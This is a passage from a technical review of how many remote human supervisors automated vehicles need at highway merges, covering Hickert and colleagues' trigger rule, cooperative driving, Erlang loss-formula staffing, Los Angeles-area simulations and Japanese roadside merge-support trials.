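This happens in quite ordinary traffic. Ignoring the small extra distance from acceleration, the sum is the number of vehicles that pass the merge point during one horizon. It reaches 1 when one vehicle passes every five seconds, or 720 an hour. Sixteen vehicles travelling at 30 metres per second on the 1,875-metre ring pass the merge point at a rate of about 920 an hour. If drivers followed at a gap of 1.8 seconds, nearly 2,000 an hour would pass.

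Hickert and colleagues reply that the sum is only an upper bound. In their first ring simulation, 18 simulated human drivers circulated on a ring of about 1,200 metres while 200 vehicles an hour merged. They also varied the horizon, the length of the ring and the number of vehicles. In every case, the merge point was in range of at least one vehicle for noticeably less time than the upper bound, because the zones overlapped heavily. When they also required the merging vehicle to be in range, a supervisor was active less than 20% of the time in favourable cases.

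If the vehicles' positions are random and independent, the chance that some vehicle is in range can be calculated exactly, without the sum. Each vehicle is out of range with probability 0.9, so all 16 are out of range with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 0.185, and at least one is in range 81% of the time. If five of the 16 are cooperative, the other 11 have human drivers. A request arises only if the vehicle nearest the merge point is in range and has a human driver, so the chance of a request is 11/16 of 81%, or 56%.

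| The five automated vehicles are | Sum of zones | Exact chance that a merge needs a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 1.60 | 81% |
| Connected | 1.11 | 69% |
| Cooperative | 0.86 | 56% |

The order is what Hickert and colleagues predict, and blocking reduces requests by 19% beyond what sharing paths achieves. The exact calculation also shows the limit of this reduction. In dense traffic, some vehicle is almost always in range, so the chance of a request comes close to the share of vehicles with human drivers. At a penetration rate of 30%, about seven merges in ten would still need a supervisor, unless bunching reduced the number further.

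A modest cut in requests can greatly reduce the share that arrive when nobody is free. For a team of twenty, reducing the offered load from ten to eight lowers that share from about 0.19% to 0.016%.

### Slowing down in front of human drivers

The blocking effect depends on a cooperative vehicle being able to slow down without causing a crash behind it. How gently it can slow down depends on how much warning it gets of the merge. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second and has to reach the merge point two seconds later than planned. If it starts braking 240 metres away, it can brake at 1.2 m/s² and arrive at 18 metres per second (40 mph). This is below the 1.67 m/s² that *Congested Traffic States* treats as comfortable braking. If it starts only 120 metres away, it has to brake at 3.3 m/s², twice the comfortable rate, and its speed drops to 10 metres per second (22 mph). Hickert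 and colleagues' proof assumes enough time to plan, and they note that a fast vehicle moments from the merge point may not be able to stop before it.

*Cooperative Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic* (Li, Chavez Armijos and Cassandras, 2023) supports the idea with a more detailed model of three vehicles. One automated vehicle has to move into a lane where a cooperating automated vehicle is travelling with a human driver behind it. If the human driver is close behind, the merging vehicle does best to move in ahead of the cooperating vehicle. The human driver then only has to keep following the same car, and the manoeuvre does not depend on predicting how that driver will react to the merging vehicle. If the gap between the cooperating vehicle and the human driver is large, the merging vehicle can move into it without disturbing anyone.

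However, Li and colleagues assume that the human driver behaves well. Their model requires the driver to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds plus a fixed distance throughout, which at 30 metres per second is more than 54 metres. It doesn't cover a driver who tailgates or is looking at a phone. The drivers simulated by Hickert and colleagues follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they always brake in response to the car in front. Running more of these simulations would not show how often a real driver fails to brake.

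Crash records give some reason for concern. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) finds that rear-end situations with a stopped leading vehicle tend to occur when an automated vehicle waits on a ramp to yield to main-road traffic at off-peak times. It links another type of rear-end situation to automated vehicles that slow in the flow of traffic. These associations don't give the risk per manoeuvre. Cooperation may also prevent some crashes, because a highway vehicle that makes room may save the merging vehicle from stopping on the ramp, where it could be hit from behind. Cooperation may therefore move some of the risk from the ramp to the highway, and nobody has yet measured whether the total goes up or down.

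Fang and colleagues argue more broadly that most research on cooperative driving treats human drivers as passive or perfectly predictable. Field experiments have found efficiency losses of up to 14% when researchers moved such systems into mixed traffic. This criticism largely doesn't apply to the trigger rule, which allows for any acceleration a human driver can manage. It does apply to the blocking effect, which depends on human drivers queuing patiently behind a vehicle that slows for no reason they can see. Hickert and colleagues left the effect on traffic flow to future work.

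### One lane and evenly spread traffic

If the road has a second lane, a driver blocked by a cooperative vehicle can pull out, pass it and return to the merging lane before the merge point. Hickert and colleagues argue that their reachable zones remain valid when vehicles change lanes, because moving sideways can only shorten the distance a vehicle covers along the road. This is true of the length of each zone, but the rule has to count more vehicles because drivers in the next lane could also move over and reach the merge point.

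Extra lanes also change how a vehicle cooperates. In the 2024 follow-up's multi-lane simulation, cooperative vehicles make room by moving to the next lane when there is space. This disrupts traffic less than braking, but it leaves the road to the merge point clear for the human drivers behind.

The assumption that traffic is evenly spread holds in free-flowing traffic, and it can hold in stop-and-go traffic if jams are equally likely to form anywhere on the ring. It fails if traffic regularly backs up at the merge, where jams are common. Hickert and colleagues exclude that case because they are concerned with high-speed merges, where the danger is greatest. The exclusion is reasonable for the trigger rule but less so for cooperation, because vehicles that repeatedly slow down before a ramp can create such a queue.

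They make a similar assumption about the ramp when they estimate how much of the time both vehicles are in range, and admit it is "more tenuous". A merging vehicle that has to give way will spend disproportionately long near the end of the ramp. While it waits there, it is always within reach of the merge point, so only the highway traffic determines whether it needs a supervisor.

### Can a vehicle know its own path?

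Connected vehicles help only if their announced paths are reliable, and a human driver who brakes suddenly can force the vehicle behind to change its plan. Hickert and colleagues answer this objection by going through the possible cases:

- If a human driver speeds up, the connected vehicle behind has more room and can keep to its plan.
- If a human driver brakes well before the merge point, the connected vehicles behind are further away still, so they are no threat to the merging vehicle.
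- If a human driver brakes well beyond the merge point, connected vehicles near the merge point do not have to react immediately.
- If a human driver brakes just before the merge point, that driver was already in range, so a supervisor is already in control of any merging vehicle that is also in range.
- If a human driver brakes just after passing the merge point and no supervisor is in control, the merging vehicle must have been too far away to reach the merge point within the horizon. The connected vehicle has at least that long to make a new plan.

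The argument is convincing for a single lane, provided that the connected vehicle sends out its new plan at once. By the same argument, the vehicle doesn't need a good model of human behaviour, because the drivers who could upset its plan at a dangerous moment are the ones who trigger a request.

*Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) is less optimistic about planning among human drivers. Their future behaviour is unknown and uncontrollable, and a planner has to predict it for the whole manoeuvre, usually at least 10 seconds. Drivers also have more choices at city junctions than in a highway lane. A connected vehicle needs a known path for only the next 5 to 8 seconds, but a cooperative vehicle has to look further ahead so that it can slow down earlier and brake more gently. In the example above, the gentle version of the manoeuvre took 10 seconds.

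The case-by-case argument is also incomplete when there is a second lane. A human driver in that lane could cut in front of a connected vehicle just before the merge point and then brake. If the rule counts only vehicles in the merging lane, this driver will not have triggered a request, and the connected vehicle may have to abandon its announced path with much less than five seconds to spare.

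## How many supervisors the cooperative scheme needs

Fewer requests can reduce staffing or improve coverage, and the size of each gain depends on how often requests overlap. Hickert and colleagues calculate this for one central team that serves every on-ramp in a road network. The way merges are divided among the ramps does not affect the result, so ten ramps with 1,000 vehicles an hour each load the team as much as a hundred ramps with 100 each.

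The estimate of how many supervisors are needed assumes that no request can wait. The trigger rule guarantees only enough time for a supervisor to take over, and a merge can't be paused, so if every supervisor is busy, the vehicle merges without supervision.

The assumption is slightly too strict for a large team. If 20 supervisors are all busy with merges that average 30 seconds, one becomes free every 1.5 seconds on average, so a vehicle that called two or three seconds earlier could often wait for one. But calling earlier requires a longer horizon, which produces more requests. Hickert and colleagues don't model that trade-off.

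### The loss formula

A. K. Erlang published the formula for this situation in 1917. He was studying telephone exchanges, where a call that found every line busy was lost. The share of requests that nobody can take is

P_k = (Aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + Aᵏ ÷ k!)

- k is the number of supervisors on duty, and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k.
- A is the offered load, λ/μ, where λ is the request rate and μ is the rate at which one supervisor can finish requests.

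Coverage is 1 − P_k. The formula for P_k is the Erlang-B formula that Hampshire and colleagues used for their national control centre, written in closed form instead of as a recursion that adds one supervisor at a time.

Each term in the second bracket represents one state of the control room, from nobody busy (the 1) to all k people busy (the last term), and is proportional to the time the team spends in that state. The number of busy people rises from i to i + 1 at rate λ and falls back at rate (i + 1)μ, because any of the i + 1 people might finish first. Over a long period these two changes must happen equally often, so the team spends A ÷ (i + 1) times as long with i + 1 people busy as with i busy.

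For two supervisors and a load of 1, the times with zero, one and two supervisors busy are in the ratio 1 : 1 : ½. Both are busy for ½ out of 2½, or a fifth of the time. Requests arrive at random moments, so a fifth of them arrive when both supervisors are busy.

### What halving the load achieves

Suppose that cooperation halves an offered load of 10. The formula gives these shares of requests missed:

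| Supervisors | Load of 10 | Load of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 54 |
| 13 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 757 |
| 15 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 535 | 1 in 3.8 million |

With 20 supervisors, halving the load A makes a missed request about 7,000 times rarer. The numerator of the formula contains A²⁰, so it shrinks by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The denominator shrinks by a factor of about 150, and dividing the first factor by the second gives about 7,000.

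The effect on staffing is much smaller. To keep the original coverage of 1 miss in 535, the operator still needs 13 people for the halved load, which is only about a third fewer. Pooling saves less here because a smaller load needs more spare people in proportion to its size.

Improving coverage by orders of magnitude can therefore sound more impressive than it is. An operator with a load of 10 could reach 1 miss in 3.8 million without cooperation by employing 30 people on each shift instead of 20. Hickert and colleagues conclude that preventing the need for supervision is more powerful than adding supervisors. In this example, halving the requests has the same effect as adding ten supervisors per shift, a saving that an operator could weigh against the cost of making the vehicles cooperate.

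High coverage also leaves supervisors idle much of the time. With 20 supervisors and a load of 5, three-quarters of the team is free on average. They could do remote assistance in the meantime, provided they can drop it instantly for a merge. If merges always come first, their coverage depends only on their own load, which is a standard result for loss systems with priorities (Zukerman, 2013, *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*). The team would therefore still miss only 1 merge in 3.8 million. With a second load of 5 from assistance, about 1 assistance request in 270 would be turned away or interrupted. Most vehicles that need assistance can wait, so this might be a good use of the idle time.

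### The published results

Hickert and colleagues present their main results for 10,000 vehicles an hour entering the highway network, and repeat the analysis for 7,000 and 17,000. They try average handling times of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. They set each human driver's reachable zone at 0.10 of the ring because the spacing of on-ramps in Washington and California implies zones of 0.08 to 0.11.

At a penetration rate of 30%, the team can cover 99.9999% of requests if the vehicles cooperate, but just over 90% if they don't. MIT News reports that the higher coverage requires one supervisor for every 47 automated vehicles.

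These figures are consistent with the paper's tables for a handling time of 60 seconds, with four cooperative vehicles and 12 human drivers on each ring. At 30% penetration, 3,000 of the 10,000 vehicles entering each hour are automated. In the version with bunched traffic, each human driver adds 0.055 to the chance of a request, so the upper limit on that chance is 0.67 and the offered load is about 33. Missing fewer than one request in a million then takes at least 64 supervisors, or one for about every 47 automated vehicles entering each hour.

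The figure of just over 90% is harder to justify, because it seems to rely on a probability greater than 1. Without cooperation, each of the 12 human drivers contributes 0.1, for a total of 1.2. Using 1.2 as the chance of a request gives a load of 60 and coverage of 94%, and allowing for the connected vehicles' own lengths and safety margins would bring coverage closer to the published figure. But a chance of 1.2 would mean 3,600 requests from 3,000 merges. Even if every merge needed a supervisor, the load would be only 50, and 64 people would cover 99.2% of requests.

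With the exact calculation from the previous section, for vehicles at random and independent positions, the difference between the two schemes shrinks further:

| Vehicles and method | Chance that a merge needs a supervisor | Offered load | Requests missed by 64 supervisors | Supervisors for 99.9999% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, upper limit | 100% | 50 | 1 in 120 | 87 |
| Cooperative, upper limit with bunching | 67% | 33 | 1 in 1.4 million | 64 |
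| Connected, exact | 72% | 36 | 1 in 150,000 | 68 |
| Cooperative, exact without bunching | 61% | 31 | 1 in 21 million | 60 |

An upper limit is sensible for deciding how many people to hire, because it errs on the side of too many. It's less suitable for comparing the two schemes, because it overstates requests from connected vehicles more than requests from cooperative ones. Cooperation saves 23 of 87 supervisors when calculated from the upper limits, but 8 of 68 when calculated from the exact figures, although bunching behind the cooperative vehicles would increase the latter saving. Cooperation still improves coverage by a factor of more than 100 in the exact case, so the exact figures support the direction of the published result much more than its size.

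### Why an even mix is hardest

More automated vehicles on the road affect the number of requests in three ways:

- More of the merging vehicles are automated, so more of them might call a supervisor.
- Fewer of the vehicles on the highway have human drivers, so fewer of them can cause a call.
- If the automated vehicles cooperate, they hold back more of the human drivers who remain.

The first effect increases the load and the other two reduce it. Unconnected vehicles produce only the first, so their offered load keeps rising until every vehicle on the road is automated. Connected vehicles produce the first two effects, and cooperative vehicles produce all three.

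The following figures use the paper's contributions for bunched traffic, with 10,000 vehicles an hour and 30 seconds per merge. The chance of a request is again an upper limit, capped at 1.

| Penetration rate | Load if connected | Load if cooperative | Supervisors for 99.9% coverage, cooperative | Automated merges per hour per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10.4 | 9.3 | 20 | 63 |
| 25% | 20.8 | 13.9 | 27 | 93 |
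| 37.5% | 31.3 | 15.3 | 29 | 129 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 14.6 | 28 | 179 |
| 75% | 25.0 | 9.0 | 20 | 375 |

The load on supervisors is greatest when automated merges and human drivers are both common. At low penetration there are few automated merges, though nearly all of them involve human drivers, and at high penetration there are few human drivers to disrupt merges. For connected vehicles, the load peaks at an even mix of automated and human-driven vehicles. Cooperation makes the peak much lower and shifts it to about 40% automated vehicles. Hickert and colleagues find the same pattern in coverage, which dips near an even mix if team size is fixed.

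They describe it as counterintuitive that a fleet needs fewer supervisors per vehicle as it grows. The last column supports this at every step, since the 20 people who handle 1,250 automated merges an hour at 12.5% penetration can handle 7,500 at 75%. The total number of supervisors, however, rises until about two vehicles in five are automated, and any real rollout would have to go through that stage first. An operator that hired for the early years expecting requests to fall would be short of staff for a long time.

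The calculation also assumes that all automated vehicles cooperate, whichever company runs them. If two companies' vehicles didn't share their paths, each company's vehicles would treat the other's as human-driven. Both companies would then be further left on this curve than if all automated vehicles were counted together.

### Watching every merge

Hickert and colleagues also estimate how many vehicles one person could supervise without any of these methods, if a person watched every highway merge. They assume an average highway trip of 15 miles at 50 mph, which takes 18 minutes, and one merge per trip. If the merge occupies a supervisor for 60 seconds, each vehicle needs a person for one-eighteenth of its trip, so one supervisor could look after 18 vehicles on the highway.

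Vehicles also travel on other roads, where there are no highway merges. Highways carry about a third of the miles driven in the United States, so Hickert and colleagues raise the figure to 52 vehicles of any kind, and give a range of 18 to 66. The adjustment is probably too small, because vehicles go faster on highways and so spend less than a third of their driving time there. If traffic on other roads averaged 25 mph, a vehicle would spend a fifth of its driving time on highways, and the figure would be 90.

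By contrast, assuming one merge per trip raises the estimate. In their 2024 follow-up, Hickert and colleagues count every lane reduction as a merge point, and many of their simulated vehicles meet several. With two supervised merges per trip, the estimate drops from 18 to nine.

A larger problem is that the estimate, like the fan-out formula, assumes each request arrives just as the supervisor finishes the previous one. Eighteen vehicles produce an offered load of exactly 1, at which a lone supervisor misses half of the requests. Larger teams come much closer to the ideal of 18 vehicles per supervisor. Zukerman tabulates how many telephone circuits are needed to lose no more than 1% of calls, and the same numbers apply to supervisors. All rows below except the first come from his table.

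| Vehicles on the highway | Offered load | Supervisors for 99% coverage | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 360 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| 1,800 | 100 | 117 | 15.4 |
| 18,000 | 1,000 | 1,029 | 17.5 |
| 180,000 | 10,000 | 9,970 | 18.1 |

The number of supervisors in the last row can be lower than the offered load because the team does no work on the 1% of requests it misses. Those 9,970 supervisors would be busy 99.3% of the time. That level of use is excellent for a telephone circuit, but people need breaks and could hardly sustain it.

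The figure of 18 is not directly comparable with the 47 vehicles per supervisor that MIT News reports. If the reconstruction above is right, 47 is the number of automated vehicles entering the highway per hour for each supervisor, whereas 18 is the number on it at one moment. With 18-minute trips, 3,000 vehicles entering per hour means about 900 on the highway at once, or 14 for each of the cooperative scheme's 64 supervisors. This is slightly below the 18 estimated for watching every merge because that estimate assumes perfect scheduling, while the 64 supervisors have enough spare capacity to miss only one request in a million. Watching every merge that reliably would take 87 people, or about ten vehicles each.

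### Two worries that matter little

The formula's usual derivation assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common. With an average of 30 seconds, about 15% of merges would be over within 5 seconds, before a person could have taken control. Hickert and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest cutting off the shortest times and simulating the result. Meanwhile, they choose average times well above the 5- to 8-second horizon.

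Zukerman explains that the share of requests missed depends on the average handling time but not on how the times are distributed. A team misses the same share whether every merge takes 30 seconds or half take 10 seconds and half take 50. *Distribution of Age of Information in the Erlang Loss System* (2026) also treats this as well known, but notes that other measures, such as how up to date a system's information is, depend on the whole distribution. The priority calculation for merges and assistance is another exception, because it relies on handling times being exponentially distributed.

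The average still has to be right. If a more realistic minimum raised it from 30 seconds to 35, the load would rise by a sixth. But an operator can measure an average fairly easily and add up the loads from different kinds of work. Six hundred merges an hour at 30 seconds each produce a load of 5, and so do 30 construction-zone requests an hour at ten minutes each. A team that handles both, without giving either priority, has a load of 10 and the same coverage as if that whole load came from merges.

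The second worry is that Hickert and colleagues say the formula requires λ to be less than μ, meaning that requests must arrive more slowly than a single supervisor can finish them. This condition, which their 2024 follow-up repeats, would restrict the formula to loads below 1 and rule out the paper's own main results. In the example with 64 supervisors, about 2,000 requests arrive per hour and each supervisor can finish 60.

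The condition isn't needed, and the published results don't depend on it. It applies to a single server with an unlimited queue, which would grow for ever if work arrived faster than the server could do it. Here there is no queue, and the number of busy supervisors can never exceed k. If ten supervisors face a load of 20, they miss about 54% of requests. That is very poor service, but the system remains stable.

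### When requests come together

The formula depends on requests arriving independently at a steady average rate. Hickert and colleagues support this by citing studies in which random (Poisson) arrivals describe traffic on ramps well. Those studies cover when vehicles arrive, but whether a vehicle requests a supervisor also depends on the traffic it meets. Two automated vehicles that come down the same ramp three seconds apart meet nearly the same highway traffic. If a line of human drivers is passing, both need a supervisor, and if the highway is empty, neither does. The proof of the formula still treats their requests as independent.

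Requests could also cluster for other reasons. A traffic light before the ramp may release vehicles in groups. Automated vehicles that make requests at one merge point may all make them again at the next. Cooperation could also cause clustering, because it gathers human drivers into groups that pass one ramp after another. Cooperation would therefore reduce the average number of requests but make them less evenly spread, and the paper's formula includes only the reduction.

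Zukerman describes a simple method, the Hayward approximation, for estimating how much this matters. It uses a ratio, Z, which is the variance of the number of people who would be busy if staff were unlimited, divided by the average of that number. Z is 1 for independent requests. The approximation divides both the load and the number of supervisors by Z, then applies the loss formula. For a load of 10 with 20 supervisors and Z = 2, it gives the same result as the loss formula for a load of 5 with 10 supervisors.

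| Variance of the number busy | 20 supervisors, load of 10 | 20 supervisors, load of 5 | Improvement from halving the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average | 1 in 535 | 1 in 3.8 million | 7,000 times |
| Twice the average | 1 in 54 | 1 in 4,600 | 85 times |
| Four times the average | 1 in 14 | 1 in 137 | 10 times |

If the variance is only twice as large, cooperation improves coverage by a factor of 85 instead of 7,000. By the formula of Daw and colleagues, requests arriving in batches of three would produce that much variance. These estimates are rough, and the method is least certain when misses are very rare. Zukerman compares the method with another approximation in a more ordinary case, with 24 servers and a load of 21, and the two give 11.5% and 11.9% of requests missed.

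A steady average rate is also a strong assumption for road traffic. Suppose the load is 15 for half the day and 5 for the other half. The average is still 10, but 20 supervisors now miss about 1 request in 29, nearly all of them during the busy half. An operator can handle predictable changes by applying the formula to each hour separately and putting more people on duty at rush hour.

Unpredictable clusters of requests are harder to plan for. Pooling distant ramps helps if the clusters are local, but not if one event affects the whole region, as the power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025. Coverage of 99.9999% allows one missed request in a million. If a team of 64 received a million requests in a year and a single event produced 100 of them at once, at least 36 would go unanswered, and the year's coverage would be at most 99.9964%. For targets this high, rare shared events can matter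 more than the everyday randomness the formula describes.

### Coverage and crashes

Even with perfect coverage, the scheme aims only for the level of safety that capable and attentive human drivers provide, which Hickert and colleagues define as sufficient. A supervised merge can still end in a crash, and a missed request need not, so the chance of a crash per request has two parts:

(coverage × chance of a crash with a supervisor) + (share missed × chance of a crash without one)

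Nobody has measured these chances for remotely supervised merges, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate how they combine. Suppose that a supervised merge ends in a crash once in 100,000 times and an unsupervised one once in 100. With 20 supervisors and a load of 10, there are about 2.9 crashes per 100,000 requests, of which 1.9 come from missed requests. Halving the load makes a missed request 7,000 times less likely and almost eliminates those 1.9 crashes, but the total falls only by a factor of three, because supervised merges still cause about 1.0 crash per 100,000 requests.

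Cooperation also halves the number of requests, so crashes in these merges fall by a factor of nearly six, provided that the merges that no longer need a supervisor are safe. Hiring ten more people would achieve only the threefold reduction, because supervisors would still carry out just as many merges and make mistakes in some of them. For safety, this is a better argument for cooperation than the number of nines in the coverage figure, but it depends on how safely the vehicles make room for one another, which can't be calculated from the loss formula.

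## Tests of the cooperative scheme in simulated and real traffic

The staffing estimates so far are for a ring road with evenly spread traffic. In their 2024 follow-up, Hickert and colleagues replaced the ring with the interstates of Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties in California. They used sensor records from Wednesday 1 August 2018 to simulate 24 hours of traffic at 1,097 merge points, and counted how many supervisors the automated vehicles would have needed at each second. No real automated vehicles or remote supervisors took part. Road trials have tested parts of the cooperation that the scheme assumes, though for other purposes.

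### From sensor counts to supervision requests

California's highway sensors, of which there are nearly 40,000, count passing vehicles in 30-second intervals. They don't show where each vehicle joined the highway or where it will leave. Suppose that 100 vehicles an hour enter at each of two ramps and 100 leave at each of two exits further on. Everyone from the first ramp might take the first exit, or only half of them might, and the counts would be the same. A simulation needs complete trips, so Hickert and colleagues reconstruct them:

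1. They take a lane-by-lane map of the interstates from OpenStreetMap, a free online map.
2. Software finds a set of routes, and a number of vehicles on each, that together roughly reproduce the count at every sensor.
3. A traffic simulator called SUMO sends the vehicles along these routes and updates their positions and speeds every second. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings taken from German highway drivers.
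4. A quarter, half or three-quarters of the vehicles count as automated, and the trigger rule checks each one that approaches a merge.

Settings from American drivers produced similar traffic but more simulation glitches. Hickert and colleagues want to know how many supervisors a day like that Wednesday would require, so they can use a simulation that doesn't match it exactly.

The trigger rule works as before, with a horizon of five seconds, justified by studies of takeover time. A request lasts from the first second in which both vehicles could reach the merge point to the last such second. If the danger passes and then returns, for example because one highway car changes lanes and another comes up behind it, the supervisor stays with the merging vehicle throughout. The number of supervisors needed at any second is the number of requests in progress. The highest of the day's 86,400 values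 is therefore the size of the smallest team that could have covered every merge, although an operator would know that number only afterwards.

The simulations cover 27 scenarios, which combine three counties, three penetration rates and three types of automated vehicle. Unconnected and connected vehicles both drive exactly as the simulated humans do, and differ only in that connected vehicles have short reachable zones. Cooperative vehicles also change lanes, when there is space, to make room for a merging vehicle.

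### Where the saving comes from

The results for Los Angeles at 50% penetration separate the effects of each part of the scheme:

| Supervision in Los Angeles, 50% automated | Supervisors at the peak | Average number busy |
|---|---|---|
| One human per automated vehicle | 10,181 | 5,317 |
| A human for every merge | 60 | 20 |
| Trigger rule, unconnected vehicles | 48 | 16.2 |
| Trigger rule, connected vehicles | 41 | 11.5 |
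| Trigger rule, cooperative vehicles | 36 | 11.3 |

The full scheme needs 10,145 fewer supervisors than assigning one human to each vehicle. The first step, having humans watch only the merges, accounts for 10,121 of that reduction. Hickert and colleagues correctly report reductions of more than 99% in all nine cooperative scenarios, but this mostly reflects how little of a highway trip is spent merging. The reductions also depend on the vehicles driving safely without human supervision the rest of the time, an assumption the simulation does not test.

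The trigger rule then cuts the peak by a fifth in Los Angeles, from 60 to 48. In San Bernardino, which is much less densely populated, it cuts the peak by more than half, from 77 to 35. The rule skips merges onto empty stretches of highway, so it lowers the peak most where there are many such stretches.

With 10,181 automated vehicles and 36 supervisors, each supervisor covers about 283 vehicles, compared with about 14 highway vehicles in the original paper's most reliable cooperative scheme. Much of the difference probably comes from handling time. In the simulation, a supervisor is busy only while the merging vehicle and a highway vehicle are both in range. At 22 metres per second, the average speed in Los Angeles, a vehicle crosses its five-second reachable zone in about six or seven seconds, unless it has to slow down. The original paper allowed 15 to 60 seconds per merge, so that a person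 could take control, finish the merge and hand the vehicle back.

If each request took 30 seconds, the average number of busy supervisors in the cooperative case would rise from 11 to about 50. Even if the peak rose fivefold, to 180, it would still be less than 2% of 10,181. The saving would therefore remain close to 99% with this more realistic handling time, but a team of 36 would be far too small.

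The fleets in these scenarios are also large by today's standards. At 25% penetration, the lowest rate in the study, Los Angeles County's interstates carry up to 5,067 automated vehicles at once, well over half the number of commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025.

### What cooperation adds

The gains in the Los Angeles table come from several sources, and cooperation in the strict sense, meaning making room for others, contributes the least to the average. It lowers the peak from 41 to 36, but the average number of busy supervisors falls only from 11.5 to 11.3. Across the three counties, the peaks compare as follows:

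| Peak supervisors, connected → cooperative | 25% automated | 50% automated | 75% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 22 → 24 | 37 → 30 | 41 → 37 |
| San Bernardino | 20 → 20 | 27 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Los Angeles | 29 → 25 | 41 → 36 | 49 → 38 |

Cooperative vehicles need a smaller team than connected ones in five of the nine cases, a team of the same size in two, and a larger one in two (Orange at 25% and, by a wider margin, San Bernardino at 50%). Hickert and colleagues suggest that cooperation may matter less on sparsely used highways such as San Bernardino's. That could explain why cooperation doesn't help there, but not why the peak rises from 27 to 33.

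The rise is more likely due to chance. Connected and unconnected vehicles drive identically, so the traffic in those scenarios is the same and only the length of the reachable zones changes. Cooperative vehicles drive differently, which changes the positions of all the vehicles behind them later in the day. The peak depends on the single busiest second, so a few extra merges that happen to coincide can raise it. The average in San Bernardino is 7.3 supervisors with or without cooperation, and the cooperative peak is lower at 75% penetration than at 50%, which also suggests chance.

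The averages, which are less sensitive to one bad moment, show a modest effect. Cooperation lowers the average by 8% to 13% in Orange and by 8% in Los Angeles at 75% penetration. In the other five cases, it changes the average by less than 3% in either direction. The exact calculation for the ring road gave a larger reduction of 19%, even without bunching.

The result may be weaker because the simulated vehicles cooperate by changing lanes, which does not hold back the human drivers behind them. Hickert and colleagues describe the lane changes as a simple policy and propose testing better ones. So far, the evidence from realistic road networks supports sharing paths much more strongly than making room.

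Making room lowers average speed only slightly in most places. In Los Angeles at 50% penetration, it falls from 22.24 to 22.19 metres per second. The largest drop is in San Bernardino at 75%, from 23.98 to 23.23 metres per second (about 3%). Cooperation there reduces neither the peak nor the average number of supervisors, so an operator would do better to have its vehicles share their paths and stay in their lanes.

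### Coverage and pooling

A team sized to one day's peak might be too small the next day. To plan for this, Hickert and colleagues put the request rate and handling time from each scenario's busiest hour into the loss formula from the original paper. They then compare unconnected and cooperative vehicles, giving each group as many supervisors as the cooperative vehicles needed at their peak. In Los Angeles at 50% penetration, that is 36 supervisors each.

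Coverage of 99.9% has three "nines", and each further nine makes a missed request ten times rarer. Cooperative vehicles gain an average of one nine at 25% penetration, four at 50% and six at 75%, for an overall average of 3.67. An operator would reach 25% first, when the gain is smallest. The comparison is with unconnected vehicles, so the gain includes the benefit of sharing paths. The averages above suggest that sharing paths accounts for most of the gain.

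Hickert and colleagues define the supervisors' service rate, μ, as total supervision time divided by the number of requests, but this is the average handling time, which is the inverse of the service rate. With 1,200 requests an hour at seven seconds each, the offered load is 2.3, but using the handling time as μ would give a load of 0.05. The mistake is probably only in the notation, because loads that small would have produced gains of ten or eleven nines at 75% penetration, and the published average is six. The peak figures are unaffected because they come from a direct count. The paper also describes a change from 99.93% to 99.997% as two nines, although it makes a missed request only about 23 times rarer.

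Pooling the three counties also reduces the number of supervisors, and Hickert and colleagues find that it saves more as the coverage target rises. The average loads in their 25% cooperative scenarios show roughly how large the effect is. They are 5.8 in Orange, 4.9 in San Bernardino and 7.0 in Los Angeles. According to the loss formula, the teams would need these numbers of people:

| Coverage | Three separate teams | One pooled team | Saving |
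|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12 + 11 + 14 = 37 | 27 | 27% |
| 99.9999% | 21 + 19 + 23 = 63 | 41 | 35% |

Teams for the busiest hour would have to be larger than this. The formula also assumes that the counties' requests are independent, but the three counties share rush hours and often weather. A pooled team copes best with a surge in one place, such as an unexpected afternoon jump in demand simulated in Los Angeles when the vehicles were unconnected.

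The simulation covers one ordinary Wednesday, with no storm or holiday traffic, so it cannot be used to estimate how often larger surges occur. Its drivers always brake for the car in front. Its supervisors never take a break, never misread a scene and can start the next merge as soon as the last one ends. Hickert and colleagues leave these human factors to later work, along with lane changes, construction zones and other events that might need a supervisor. The simulator also has the exact position of every vehicle, while the sensors of a real vehicle on a ramp may not detect the traffic it is about to join.

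### Merging with help from the roadside

Japan has tested one way of giving vehicles this information. Sensors beside the main road measure the speed and position of approaching traffic and send them to a vehicle on the merging road. *Release of effect verification of "Merging Support Information Provision System" by FOT* (National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management, 2022) reports the first tests of the current version, which used human drivers on a test track. The merging driver saw the positions and speeds of five vehicles on the main road, and the largest gap between them. With an acceleration lane only 50 metres long, all 75 merges succeeded with this information and 65 of 75 succeeded without it. Most of the failures came when the main traffic was moving at 90 km/h, where 7 of 15 drivers without the information ran out of lane. This shows that knowing about the traffic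 early helps on a short ramp, but every driver on the track was part of the experiment, so the tests did not measure how well the system works in ordinary traffic.

In 2025, automated buses carrying visitors to the World Expo used a similar system on a public expressway in Osaka. 川﨑 and 中田 report on the first two months, from February to April, in *自動運転に資する路車協調システムについて*. The sensors measured other vehicles ten times a second, and the system took about 120 milliseconds to process each measurement before sending it over the mobile network. A human driver stayed on board and could intervene.

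At one junction, where the bus had to change lanes, it completed 90.8% of 142 manoeuvres automatically. At an entrance further on, where other vehicles joined the main road the bus was already on, it completed 98.3% of 117. Video of the interventions at the junction showed another vehicle close to the bus, but it was not yet clear whether the roadside equipment or the bus had caused the problem. By September 2025 the junction had improved. Hanshin Expressway's *大阪駅・中之島駅ルート（阪神高速）の結果* (2026) reports one intervention at each site that month, in 161 manoeuvres across the two sites.

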